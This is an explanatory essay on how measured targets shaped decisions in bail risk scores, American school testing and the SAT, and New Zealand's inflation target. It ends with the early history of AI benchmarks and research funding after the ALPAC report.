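Reformers often hoped that risk scores would reduce the number of people in jail, especially those held before trial because they could not afford bail. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless the judge gave a reason for doing otherwise.

Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, compared bail decisions before and after the law in records of more than a million criminal cases. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only 4 points. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial also increased. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the influence of other changes around the same time, but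 it is hard to see what could have hidden an effect near 37 points.

The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the small initial improvement had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and that judges faced no oversight or penalties for ignoring the scores. It also described 2019 research which found that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and demand cash when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges interpreted "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning sign for Black defendants.

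Recommendations did influence some Kentucky judges. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares cases in which bail judges received recommendations with cases in which they didn't. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that these recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If a judge releases someone who then commits a murder, newspapers may report it, but hardly anyone hears about a harmless person kept in jail. This supports the less flattering interpretation of Porter's theory, that officials use numbers to avoid blame.

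Defenders of risk scores think judges should override them less often. This is difficult to test because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Using statistical methods they developed to address this problem, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022) that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018, using New York City records, that an algorithm could reduce crime by released defendants by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime.

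The New York figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm makes the decisions, and Kentucky's experience suggests that real judges would not follow it so closely. Both studies also measure success by recorded misconduct, so a judge who knowingly accepts the risk of releasing a parent to keep a child out of care may be counted as having made a mistake. Still, the evidence puts the burden of proof on judges who say they override scores because they can spot dangerous people.

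Risk scores have lost some political support as an alternative to cash bail. In 2020 California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to identify places that had largely ended cash bail, so that the government could consider withholding federal money from them. In federal prisons, however, a score called PATTERN, created under a 2018 law, helps determine who can use credits for earlier release. The salient factor score has also survived the abolition of federal parole for new offenders. In February 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still required the Parole Commission to use it for prisoners sentenced under District of Columbia law, and allowed decisions outside the guidelines.

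## School tests and admission tests

Parole boards adopted scores partly to defend their own decisions, but American schoolteachers had less choice about tests. Reformers who distrusted teachers introduced written exams in Boston's schools in 1845, and from the 1990s state and federal governments punished schools for low scores. Universities chose to ask applicants for test scores, and most stopped requiring them around 2020.

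### Boston in 1845

In the early nineteenth century, American schools held yearly exhibitions of speeches, debates, plays and music to show what they had achieved. In Boston, a committee also visited each grammar school, questioned some pupils aloud and filed a short report. In his review of William Reese's history *Testing Wars in the Public Schools* (2013), Luther Spoehr notes that pupils received the questions in advance and knew which ones they would have to answer. A parent could see that the best pupils performed well, but not what the others had learned.

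Horace Mann, the secretary of the Massachusetts Board of Education, believed the masters who ran Boston's grammar schools relied too much on memorisation and flogging. According to Reese's essay *First Race to the Top* (2013), Mann offended the masters in 1844 by reporting that Prussia's schools were better than America's, and the two sides attacked each other in print. That December, voters put several of Mann's allies on the city's School Committee, including his close friend Samuel Gridley Howe. The next summer, Howe's examiners brought printed questions the masters had never seen and gave the top classes an hour to answer on each subject.

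Most questions came straight from textbooks. About 84% of pupils could name the principal lakes of North America, but only 7% could list the waters a ship would cross between Pittsburgh and Vienna. Another question asked pupils to multiply four fractions (5/9, 4/5, 4/7 and 7/9) and take the square root of the result. The examiners also tried to catch pupils who had memorised facts without understanding them. *Remembering History* (Hampel, 2013) reports that 38% knew the date of President Jefferson's embargo, but only 28% could define the word.

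The 530 pupils scored 30% on average, which shocked a city proud of its schools. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Lessons From the Past* (1992), a history written for Congress, reports 17,216 correct answers out of a possible 57,873. But the pupils gave only 31,159 answers, so about 55% of those were right, and blanks made up about two-thirds of the lost marks. Some pupils may have run out of time. According to Lehigh University's *History of Standardized Testing*, teachers also objected that the questions had little to do with what they had taught.

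Howe wanted "positive information, in black and white", and a table ranking the schools was much easier to understand than a committee's impressions. But the reformers already thought the schools were bad and were not testing them to find out. *Lessons From the Past* concludes that they chose the tests' content mainly to make the masters look as bad as possible.

The masters were well educated and politically connected, but their opponents used the test scores against them. Four masters lost their jobs, partly because of the scores, and power moved to people further from the classroom, such as state officials and, from 1851, a city superintendent. In that respect the Boston tests fit Scott's account of central control better than Porter's theory, which would suggest that the masters themselves adopted the scores for protection.

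Published scores also let parents check teachers and administrators, but Boston's parents did not welcome this. Many accused Howe of deliberately embarrassing their children, and he lost his seat at the next election. Twentieth-century parents had more use for the mental tests Porter describes, which could help decide whether a child deserved faster promotion or a place at a selective university.

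Many of the problems of later testing appeared almost at once. Howe's examiners caught one master leaking questions. In 1850 the chairman of the examining committee wrote that comparison of schools "cannot be just" when pupils' homes and circumstances differed so much. Reese concludes that an examination meant to expose rote learning encouraged more of it. Other cities copied the tests anyway, though neither state nor federal government required them to, and by the 1870s publishers were selling books to coach pupils for them.

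### No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, put almost every American public school under a testing system with penalties. According to *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010), the law's supporters reasoned that parents and voters cannot easily monitor teachers, whose interests may differ from theirs. Many in Congress also doubted that states would look after poor and minority pupils if nobody published their results.

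Each state had to test reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8, roughly ages 8 to 14, and once in high school. The state set a pass mark, called proficiency, and a target for the share of pupils who reached it. The target had to rise to 100% by 2014. A school had to meet it for all its pupils together and for each sizeable group, such as Black, Hispanic, poor and disabled pupils, so that a good average could not hide a neglected minority. Schools that took federal money for poor pupils and kept missing the target had to let pupils transfer, then pay for tutoring, and eventually replace staff or reorganise. Only about 1% of eligible pupils transferred in the 2003–04 school year.

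A pass-rate target gives a school credit only when a pupil crosses the pass mark. Suppose the mark is 60, and a teacher with a class of 25 has time to give extra lessons to one of two pupils, who score 35 and 57. The lessons would add 20 points to the weaker pupil's score or 5 points to the other's. Helping the weaker pupil raises the class average by 0.8 points but leaves the pass rate unchanged, because 55 is still a fail. Helping the pupil on 57 raises the average by 0.2 points and the pass rate by 4 percentage points. Extra lessons for a pupil on 85 would not affect the pass rate. A school might still help the weaker pupil, who could pass in a later year, but it would have to survive the lower pass rate until then.

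In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) looked for this pattern in Chicago. The Illinois state test had few consequences for schools in 2001 but determined their standing under the Act in 2002. Neal and Schanzenbach compared fifth-graders who took it in 2002 with fifth-graders from the year before who had earned similar scores in third grade. Pupils in the middle, near the pass mark, did better under the new rules. The weakest pupils did no better in either subject, and the evidence on the strongest was mixed. Sixth-graders showed a similar pattern after Chicago introduced its own penalties in 1996.

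Findings from other places differ on which pupils lost out. In Washington state, John Krieg found that both the weakest and the strongest pupils did worse when their school faced sanctions. Dale Ballou and Matthew Springer used a low-stakes test in seven states and found modest gains in mathematics, particularly among weaker pupils. The Act gave every school a reason to neglect pupils far from the passing mark, but some schools evidently did not neglect them.

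States could also make the target easier by lowering the score needed to count as proficient. Peterson and Lastra-Anadón (2010) compared states' own results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a sample of pupils in every state. Except for Massachusetts in mathematics, every state reported a higher share of proficient pupils than the federal results showed, by 37 percentage points on average. Tennessee reported that over 90% of its fourth-graders were proficient in mathematics in 2009, while the federal figure was 28%. Part of the gap exists because the federal standard for proficiency is deliberately high, but that does not explain why Tennessee's gap was so much wider than average.

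### Cheating and coaching

Teachers who could not get enough pupils over the mark sometimes changed the answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), searched for this in Chicago's records from 1993 to 2000, which held pupils' answers to every question. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and sagged the next, as they would if the pupils had not really learned anything. Rank every class by its gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and let *g* be a class's rank this year and *h* the same pupils' rank next year. Its suspicion score is

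*g*² + (1 − *h*)².

A class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.05 scores about 1.8, while one that ranks 0.95 and then 0.6, as a good teacher's might, scores about 1.1. Jacob and Levitt also searched for odd answers, such as many weak pupils giving the same correct answers to the last and hardest questions. Far more classes ranked high on both measures than chance would explain. They estimated that a teacher or administrator cheated seriously in 4–5% of classrooms a year, and thought the true rate was higher because their method missed most small alterations.

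In 2002 the city let them retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows how much reading scores had risen since the previous spring, according to each test. (The figures for random classes combine reading and mathematics.)

| Type of class | Gain on official test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
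| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected cheats' extra gains vanished, while the classes that seemed to have good teachers kept theirs.

Teachers also cheated more where the incentives to do so were stronger. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began to hold back pupils who failed. In a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points, and the policy of holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Cheating did not change significantly in strong classes. Teachers were most likely to cheat for pupils a little below the national norm, whom a few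 altered answers could lift over it. Yet no elementary school on probation lost its staff in those years.

Honest teaching can inflate scores too, because a test covers only part of a subject. Suppose a year of mathematics has 100 topics and the test always covers the same 40. Pupils who know 50 topics, spread evenly, score 50%. If the teacher concentrates on the tested topics, the pupils might learn 35 of those 40 and only 15 of the other 60. They still know 50 topics, but they score 88%. They would score 50% on a new test that drew evenly on all 100 topics.

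In 1991, the testing specialist Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported on a large school district that they agreed not to name. When the district switched to a different mathematics test, third-graders' average score fell by about half a school year. Within four years, scores on the new test had recovered. Koretz's team then gave some pupils the old test, and they did about half a year worse on it than earlier classes had done when it counted. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores on the state's own test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, while the state's results on the federal test did not rise.

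### Was the Act worth it?

To judge the Act fairly, Dee and Jacob used scores from the federal test, which schools had no reason to coach for. About 30 states had adopted similar penalties before 2002, so the Act changed much less there. They calculated the earlier trend in scores for those states and for the others, then checked whether scores after 2002 rose further above the trend in the states where the penalties were new.

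Dee and Jacob found that by 2007 the Act had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 7.2 points, or 0.23 standard deviations, in states new to such penalties. The gain was about a quarter of the gap between Black and white pupils' scores in 2000. Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils. Strong and weak pupils gained by similar amounts, which suggests that the neglect in Chicago was not the national pattern. Reading scores did not improve, although schools gave reading more time.

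The Act also raised spending by about $570 a year per pupil, with no matching increase in federal money. Dee and Jacob estimate that the gain in mathematics would add at least $13,300 to a pupil's lifetime earnings, valued at age nine, more than twice the extra cost of eight years of school. Their estimate leaves out what pupils lost, such as class time in science and social studies. In a 2001 survey of elementary teachers, about 36% of those in states with high-stakes tests said they spent more than 30 hours a year on test preparation, compared with 12% in states where the tests had few consequences.

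Even so, the gain in mathematics looks real and large enough to justify some of this. It probably depended on the penalties, since earlier state schemes that only published scores had no clear effect, but it didn't depend on a pass mark. Congress could have rewarded schools for each pupil's progress, so that lessons for the pupil on 35 would have counted.

The 100% target destroyed the Act's credibility. By 2011 nearly half of public schools were missing their targets, including many that parents thought good, and the Obama administration began excusing states from the rule. In December 2015 Congress replaced the Act with a law that kept the yearly tests but let the states decide most of the consequences. Supporters of the Act had often said that schools should copy business. A VoxEU column points out the irony that, in the same years, economists were trying to explain why private firms so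 rarely tie pay to objective measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of competing tasks was one of their explanations.

### The SAT's promise of fairness

The College Board, an association of American colleges and schools, first gave the SAT to about 8,000 applicants in 1926. Many leading colleges had relied on examinations that suited a few private schools, but the new test was supposed to identify able students from any school. In the 1930s Harvard used the SAT to choose scholarship students from parts of the country that had rarely sent students there.

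Harvard used greater discretion in admissions to reduce its number of Jewish students without announcing a quota. In the early 1920s a growing number of Jewish applicants were getting in on their academic record, and Harvard's president, A. Lawrence Lowell, wanted fewer of them. In 1926 the university began to give more weight to "character", which its own staff assessed. The sociologist Jerome Karabel found that the Jewish share of the entering class soon fell from more than a quarter in 1925 to about 15%.

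Critics of the SAT mainly object that it rewards wealth. Children from the richest 1% of American families are about 13 times as likely as children from low-income families to score 1300 or more out of 1600. Private coaching explains little of this, since a 2009 review by Derek Briggs found that it adds about 30 points on average. Most of the difference builds up over years of unequal schooling. The test can therefore measure how well prepared applicants are and still favor those from richer families.

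### Suspension and return

When the pandemic closed test centres in 2020, most colleges made scores optional, and the University of California eventually stopped considering them. Early that year, a faculty task force had reported that scores predicted first-year results at the university better than high-school grades did, and were especially informative about disadvantaged students. The university's governing board still voted unanimously to drop the requirement. Pupils and campaign groups were already suing over the test as discriminatory, and evidence of its accuracy was not enough to keep it once so many people thought it illegitimate.

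The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) restored its admission test requirement in March 2022. Its admissions office said scores helped it judge who could manage the compulsory mathematics and physics, and helped it find well-prepared applicants whose schools offered no advanced courses. Dartmouth, Yale, Brown, Harvard and Caltech followed in 2024.

In one of two studies that did much to support these decisions, John Friedman, Bruce Sacerdote and Michele Tine examined students at a group of the most selective private universities. Students who scored 1600 on the SAT earned college grades 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than students from similar backgrounds who scored 1200. The difference between students with high-school averages of 4.0 and 3.2 was less than 0.1. But these universities admit few people with ordinary grades unless something else about them is exceptional,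 so grades are unlikely to predict much among the students they admit. Elaine Allensworth and Kallie Clark found in 2020 that among graduates of Chicago's public high schools, who went to many kinds of colleges, high-school grades were a much better predictor of finishing a degree than scores on the ACT, the SAT's rival. A highly selective university therefore has a better case for requiring a test than most colleges do.

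In the other study, from Dartmouth, Sacerdote, Tine and Douglas Staiger found that many disadvantaged applicants had withheld scores that would have helped them. A pupil with a score of 1450 might see that most Dartmouth students had scored higher and withhold it, without knowing that the admissions office would compare it with the usual scores at the pupil's own school. They estimated that reporting scores raised high-scoring disadvantaged applicants' chance of admission from 2.9% to 10.2%. Those who reported may have had stronger applications in other ways, but the gap is large. The gap also depends on the discretion of Dartmouth's staff, who interpret the same score differently for different applicants.

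### What replaces a missing score

When a college drops the test, the rest of the application counts for more. Suppose rich applicants lead poor ones by 20 points on the test and by 30 on everything else, such as essays, activities and recommendations. If the college weights the two equally, the rich applicants' overall lead is 25 points, and dropping the test widens it to 30. If their lead on everything else were only 10 points, dropping the test would narrow the overall lead from 15 to 10. The argument about fairness therefore depends on whether wealth affects the test more than it affects whatever replaces it.

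Essays do not look like a fairer substitute. A 2021 study by AJ Alvero and colleagues of essays by 60,000 applicants to the University of California found that essay content was more closely related to family income than SAT scores were. Activities and recommendations can favour the rich too, since they depend on what a school offers and how much time its counsellors have. Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman reported in 2023 that children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely to attend a highly selective private college as middle-class children with the same test scores. Most of the difference came from preferences for the children of alumni, the recruitment of athletes, and higher ratings for non-academic qualities. Test scores predicted success after college, but none of these three factors did.

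Colleges gave out these advantages while they still required the SAT, so a test does not prevent favouritism, but it does make it easier to detect. Chetty and colleagues could show that rich applicants got extra help only by comparing them with others who had the same scores. A college that collects no scores can still favour the children of its graduates, and outsiders will find it much harder to prove.

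Removing the test has helped some applicants. Christopher Bennett studied nearly 100 private colleges that made scores optional between 2005 and 2016. Their enrolment of students from underrepresented racial groups rose by 10–12% relative to similar colleges, or about one percentage point of the student body. The results were more worrying at the University of California, San Diego, where a faculty report in November 2025 found that the number of new students with mathematics below high-school level had risen nearly thirtyfold in five years, to about one in eight new students. Many of them had excellent school grades in mathematics. The report attributed the rise to the pandemic, grade inflation and the loss of the tests. Without scores, though, the university could hardly tell which grades were inflated.

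### Federal pressure

More than 90% of four-year colleges did not require test scores from students entering in autumn 2026, according to FairTest, a group that campaigns against such requirements. The most selective universities have moved the other way. By October 2025, every Ivy League university except Columbia had brought back a testing requirement or set a date for doing so.

By then the federal government was pressing for tests as well. It suspected that universities were still favouring Black and Hispanic applicants after the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Education Department to collect more data on admissions, and the department designed a survey that asked selective colleges for applicants' scores and grades by race and sex. These figures could reveal discrimination, but they could also suggest it where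 there is none, because groups of admitted students may differ in average scores even if a college applies the same standard to everyone.

In October 2025 the administration offered nine universities favourable treatment in federal funding if they signed a compact. Among many other things, the compact would have made them require applicants to take the SAT or a similar test. Most of the nine declined. MIT was the first to decline. Its president, Sally Kornbluth, pointed out that MIT already required the test and objected that the compact would restrict its independence.

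## Inflation targets at central banks

A central bank influences prices mainly through interest rates. When it raises them, people and firms borrow and spend less, so prices rise more slowly, but some workers usually lose their jobs. In New Zealand the finance minister made these decisions until the mid-1980s, and from the early 1970s prices rose by roughly 10 to 15% in most years. *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (McDermott and Williams, 2018) describes how successive governments tightened policy and then backed down once output and employment began to weaken. After that, the public had little reason to believe a politician who promised low inflation.

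In 1990 New Zealand became the first country to adopt a formal inflation target. Almost all developed countries now have one, and many economists consider the policy a success.

### Why people doubt a promise of low inflation

Suppose workers and employers agree on wages for the coming year expecting prices to rise by 2%. If prices rise by 5% instead, labour is cheaper than employers expected, so they hire more people. Unexpected inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the American public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so each extra percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

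Their model describes a bank that weighs these gains against the harm inflation does. If *i* is inflation and *e* is the inflation people expected, the bank's loss in a simple version is

½*i*² − *b*(*i* − *e*),

where *b* is the weight on surprises. Let *b* be 6. Raising inflation by a little costs the bank *i* per point through the first term and gains it 6 per point through the second, so it keeps going until inflation reaches 6%. That is its best choice whatever people expect.

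| People expect | The bank delivers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 6% | −18 |
| 6% | 6% | 18 |
| 6% | 0% | 36 |

If people believed a promise of zero inflation, the bank would do best by breaking it. People can work this out, so they expect 6% inflation, and the bank delivers it. Because nobody is surprised, employment does not rise, and the loss is 18. If the bank instead delivered zero inflation after people had agreed wages for 6%, labour would be too expensive, firms would cut jobs, and the loss would rise to 36.

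Barro and Gordon assume that the bank wants exactly what the public wants. The distrust arises because the bank would gain by breaking its promise, like the employer who would save money by withholding a promised bonus, and not because the bank is corrupt or incompetent. One weakness of the model is that Barro and Gordon assume inflation is costly without explaining why, and they admit that economists had no very convincing account of those costs.

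Concern for its reputation can restrain the bank. Suppose people who have been fooled expect 6% for one year and then trust the bank again. Breaking a promise of zero gains 18 now and costs 18 next year, which is worth less than 18 today, so nobody should believe that promise. They can believe a less ambitious one. If the bank discounts the future at an annual rate *r*, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is

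6*r*/(2 + *r*).

When *r* is 10%, this is about 0.3%. For a minister who faces an election and cares half as much about next year as about this year, *r* is 100% and the figure is 2%. This is a reason to give the decision to somebody with a longer view, or to add a penalty that the law can enforce.

### A figure from a television interview

In 1986 Roger Douglas, the finance minister in New Zealand's reforming Labour government, asked officials how to protect monetary policy from short-term politics. Inflation had fallen to 9% by March 1988, but he worried that the public expected it to settle at 5 to 7%. On 1 April he told a television interviewer that he was aiming for "around 0 or 0 to 1 percent". Sherwin recalled in *Inflation targeting*, a speech he gave as the Reserve Bank's deputy governor, that Douglas had not consulted officials or, apparently, his parliamentary colleagues.

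The Reserve Bank then had to turn the remark into a target. Price indexes tend to overstate inflation. According to Quartz, the bank's staff estimated the overstatement at about 0.75 percentage points, rounded it up to 1, and arrived at a ceiling of 2%. Michael Reddell, who worked on the target, admitted that "it wasn't ruthlessly scientific."

The bank had done little research that could have produced a better figure. Silverstone (2014), in *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*, describes a March 1987 survey of about 25 of the bank's economists, which asked whether the bank should have an explicit path for inflation, either public or internal. Twelve replied, seven in favour and five against. The bank's quarterly reviews of monetary policy at the time charted the money supply, interest rates and exchange rates, but not inflation.

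McDermott and Williams say that research on the credibility problem heavily influenced the 1989 law that made the bank independent. A Reserve Bank speech published by the BIS, an international organisation of central banks, gives more credit to "the Harvard Business School". New Zealand was then giving the heads of its public agencies more freedom and holding them to measurable results. Officials first considered holding the bank to a measure of the money supply, but they could not find one with a stable relationship to prices, so they chose inflation itself.

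Management reform explains why the governor's contract contained a number, but not why the number became famous. According to Sherwin, officials had expected the contract to attract no more attention than any other chief executive's. It became a public agreement because Douglas wanted to change what sceptical employers, unions and investors expected, which a target in a private contract could not do.

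### What the governor signed

The 1989 law dropped the bank's older duties to promote production, trade and employment, leaving price stability as the only aim of monetary policy. In March 1990 the governor, Don Brash, and the new finance minister, David Caygill, signed the first agreement. It was published in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990) and required inflation of 0 to 2% by the year ending December 1992. It allowed the target to be renegotiated after a change in sales tax, a large swing in import or export prices, a natural disaster or an outbreak of livestock disease, but not after a rise in wages.

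The governor could lose his job for "inadequate performance". In *Inflation targeting 14 years on*, Brash recalled asking why the agreement would bind him rather than the bank. The minister in charge of the bill replied that the government could not fire the whole bank but could fire him.

In return, Brash could set monetary policy as he saw fit. A minister who wanted him to pursue a different goal had to issue a public order, and as of 2025 none had. Unlike the US Army Corps of Engineers, which lost discretion when it accepted uniform rules, the Reserve Bank gained discretion, because the target took it mostly from ministers. When the government announced an expansionary budget a few months before the 1990 election, the bank tightened policy. The main opposition party promised lower interest rates, but said it would achieve them through a tighter budget and labour reform rather than by pressuring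 the bank.

### Did the target lower inflation?

New Zealand's inflation fell below 2% in 1991, ahead of schedule, and averaged about 2% over the next decade. But Te Ara's *Legislating for independence* notes that inflation was already below 5% before the new framework began. Works in Progress' *How one Kiwi tamed inflation* (2025) reports that as inflation fell, unemployment rose from 6.4% to 11% between 1988 and 1991, though the 1987 stock market crash and the government's other reforms probably contributed.

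In Barro and Gordon's model, a central bank can lower inflation without job losses if everyone believes its promise to do so. Brash cites a study by Guy Debelle which found that New Zealand lost about as much output for each point of lower inflation as Australia did, although Australia had no target until its inflation had come down. Brash still thinks New Zealand's target helped a little. He remembers that the head of the trade union council disliked the target but campaigned for modest wage claims because he expected the bank to stick to it.

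Ball and Sheridan (2004), in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, compared seven rich countries that adopted inflation targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. Average inflation fell from 5.8% to 1.9% in the first group and from 3.7% to about 2% in the second. The fall was 2.2 percentage points larger in the targeting countries, but their inflation had started higher, and unusually high inflation tends to fall anyway. After adjusting for starting inflation, Ball and Sheridan estimated that a target lowered inflation by only 0.55 percentage points, which could easily be chance. They found no clear benefit for growth or long-term interest rates either.

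In Ball and Sheridan's data, New Zealand's inflation fell from 10.2% to 1.9% with a target, and Portugal's fell from 10.6% to 3.5% without one. But Portugal had to meet conditions for joining the euro. Only four of the thirteen countries without inflation targets had no announced rule of any kind. The others were holding an exchange rate, qualifying for the euro or following a money supply target. The study therefore supports the claim that inflation targets worked no better than other public commitments more strongly than the claim that such commitments are useless. However, Ball and Sheridan found no systematic difference between the four countries without a rule and the rest.

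The economist Mark Gertler, commenting on the paper, objected that countries may have adopted targets because their inflation was high, and the targets may then have brought it down. Adjusting for starting inflation would hide that effect, and twenty countries are too few to separate the two explanations. In *Does Inflation Targeting Make a Difference?*, Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel concluded that targets do help countries reach lower inflation in the long run and soften the effect of oil-price shocks.

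There is better evidence that targets keep expectations steady once inflation is low. A Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper, described in Works in Progress, found that after a jump in inflation, expected inflation rose much less in countries with targets than in those without. When New Zealand raised the bottom of its target range from 0% to 1% in 2002, long-run expectations rose immediately, so people were evidently paying attention to the target. But a target cannot prevent a surge in inflation, which passed 7% in New Zealand in 2022.

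### What may have limited the damage

Several features may explain why inflation targets did less harm than many other measured objectives, though nobody has isolated which ones mattered. Households care about the prices they pay, and a consumer price index measures those prices fairly directly. Central banks had previously targeted the money supply, which mattered only because it was supposed to predict prices.

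Even a close measure can sometimes move in the wrong direction. New Zealand's price index in 1990 included mortgage costs, so raising interest rates to reduce inflation at first pushed measured inflation up. The agreement required the bank to publish an alternative index without this flaw and to make sure reputable outsiders could verify it.

The bank also has little opportunity to tamper with the result. The 1999 agreement, reprinted in Scoop's *Policy Targets Agreement*, defined the target by the index "as published by Statistics New Zealand". For several years before that, the bank calculated "underlying inflation" itself by removing the effects of shocks such as tax changes, and the governor's performance was judged on the result. Brash later called this a "perception problem". Outsiders had to take the adjustments on trust, although there is no sign that the bank abused them, since its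 own figures showed inflation above the 2% ceiling in 1995 and 1996.

Renegotiating the target after every shock soon proved impractical, so from December 1990 the bank could miss it for specified reasons if it explained them. Later agreements made the list of reasons open-ended and required the bank to meet the target only over the medium term. In 2008 oil prices pushed inflation well above the target range as the global financial crisis struck. The bank cut its interest rate by 5.75 percentage points within a year, and longer-term inflation expectations stayed inside the range. It probably could not have done this in 1990, before people believed it was serious about controlling inflation.

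Finally, pursuing the measured goal, inflation, often helps with the unmeasured one, employment. When people spend less, both inflation and employment fall, and a bank that cuts interest rates to get inflation back to target also saves jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the two tasks are complements. They conflict when something like an oil shock raises prices and destroys jobs at the same time.

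### Jobs, house prices and the changing mandate

Critics raised the problem of employment before the law passed. Ten of the 23 submissions to the parliamentary committee questioned giving monetary policy a single objective. The 0 to 2% target made the problem worse, because the bank learned that it could keep inflation within such a narrow range only by causing large swings in the rest of the economy.

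House or share prices can also boom dangerously while the price index stays stable. Brash raised this worry in 2002, pointing to Japan's bubble and its collapse. The 1990 agreement had already required the bank to consider the soundness of the financial system, but house prices and household debt still rose quickly in the mid-2000s. The bank argued that other policies could deal with them better, and in 2013 it restricted mortgages with small deposits.

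Critics also say the 2% target is too low. If lenders normally want 1% more than inflation, interest rates will be about 3% when inflation is 2%, and the bank can cut them by 3 points before reaching zero. With 4% inflation, it could cut them by 5. *Low inflation targeting is such a dubious idea* (Quiggin, 2024) cites a 2017 survey in which most American economists agreed that a higher target would help central banks fight recessions. The 2% figure began as a television remark plus a rounded correction, so it could well be wrong by a point or two. But if a bank raises its target, people may expect it to do so again.

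New Zealand has changed its instructions to the bank repeatedly:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Range becomes 0–3% |
| 1999 | Bank must avoid unnecessary swings in output, interest rates and the exchange rate |
| 2002 | Range becomes 1–3%, on average over the medium term |
| 2012 | Bank must focus on 2% and monitor asset prices |
| 2018 | New agreement reflects a planned employment goal |
| 2023 | New government removes the employment goal |

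Many of these changes had political causes. According to Croaking Cassandra's *Raising the inflation target….in 2002* (2016), the 1996 range came from a coalition deal, and the bank accepted it but had not asked for it. The employment goal had no number. McDermott and Williams defend this by arguing that unemployment can fall because people find work or because they give up looking, and that the two call for different policies. Decisions also moved from the governor alone to a committee, which made it harder to say whom a government should fire.

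In July 2026 Winston Peters, leader of the New Zealand First party, said he favoured bringing back the employment goal, and in August the Labour Party promised to do so. Economists quoted in BusinessDesk's *Reserve Bank dual mandate not expected to move interest rate dial* said this would make little difference. The bank was then facing the kind of shock that makes the two goals conflict. In September it raised interest rates although growth was "lacklustre", according to Central Banking's *New Zealand tightens policy as inflation remains above target* (2026). By November unemployment had reached 5.7%, while high fuel costs were helping to keep inflation above 2%. The governor, Anna Breman, said the goal was still to bring inflation back to 2% over the medium term, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand central bank outlines inflation outlook amid uneven recovery* (2026).

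## Benchmarks and the funding of AI research

Like New Zealand's finance ministers, early AI researchers made promises they could not keep. The American government agencies that paid for most of their work stopped funding machine translation and speech recognition in the 1960s, and much of the rest of AI in the late 1980s. Speech researchers regained funding by agreeing to compete on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Within a generation, benchmark scores had become the main way AI researchers judged one another's work, even when they had no government sponsor to reassure.

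### Promises that nobody could check

In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee on machine translation at the request of the National Science Foundation. Its chairman, John Pierce, was a senior executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. Pierce (1965) took machine translation to mean producing useful text without human translation or editing, and concluded that nobody had yet translated general scientific text this way. After eight years of work at Georgetown University, people still had to correct the output, which made the process slower and more expensive than human translation.

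ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found no immediate prospect of better machine translation. According to Hutchins (2014), it put the cost of machine translation at twice that of human translation. Hutchins adds that the output had satisfied many readers who needed information quickly. The report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996). Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions, including the CIA, still had projects.

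Pierce turned to speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, comparing its appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". His more useful complaint was that a typical researcher spent a lot of money on an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything the next researcher could build on. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. Liberman wrote in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the speech recognition pioneer, that the letter did even more damage than the translation report.

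DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, made one more large attempt at speech recognition between 1971 and 1976. It set numerical goals, including a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10%, but the teams worked on different tasks. In a 1977 review, Dennis Klatt reported that Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system had understood 95% of its test sentences, while a system from the company BBN had understood 44%. But the grammar of Harpy's sentences allowed an average of only about 33 possible words at each point, compared with nearly 200 for BBN's. Nobody could tell from these figures which team had the better technology, and DARPA did not fund a successor.

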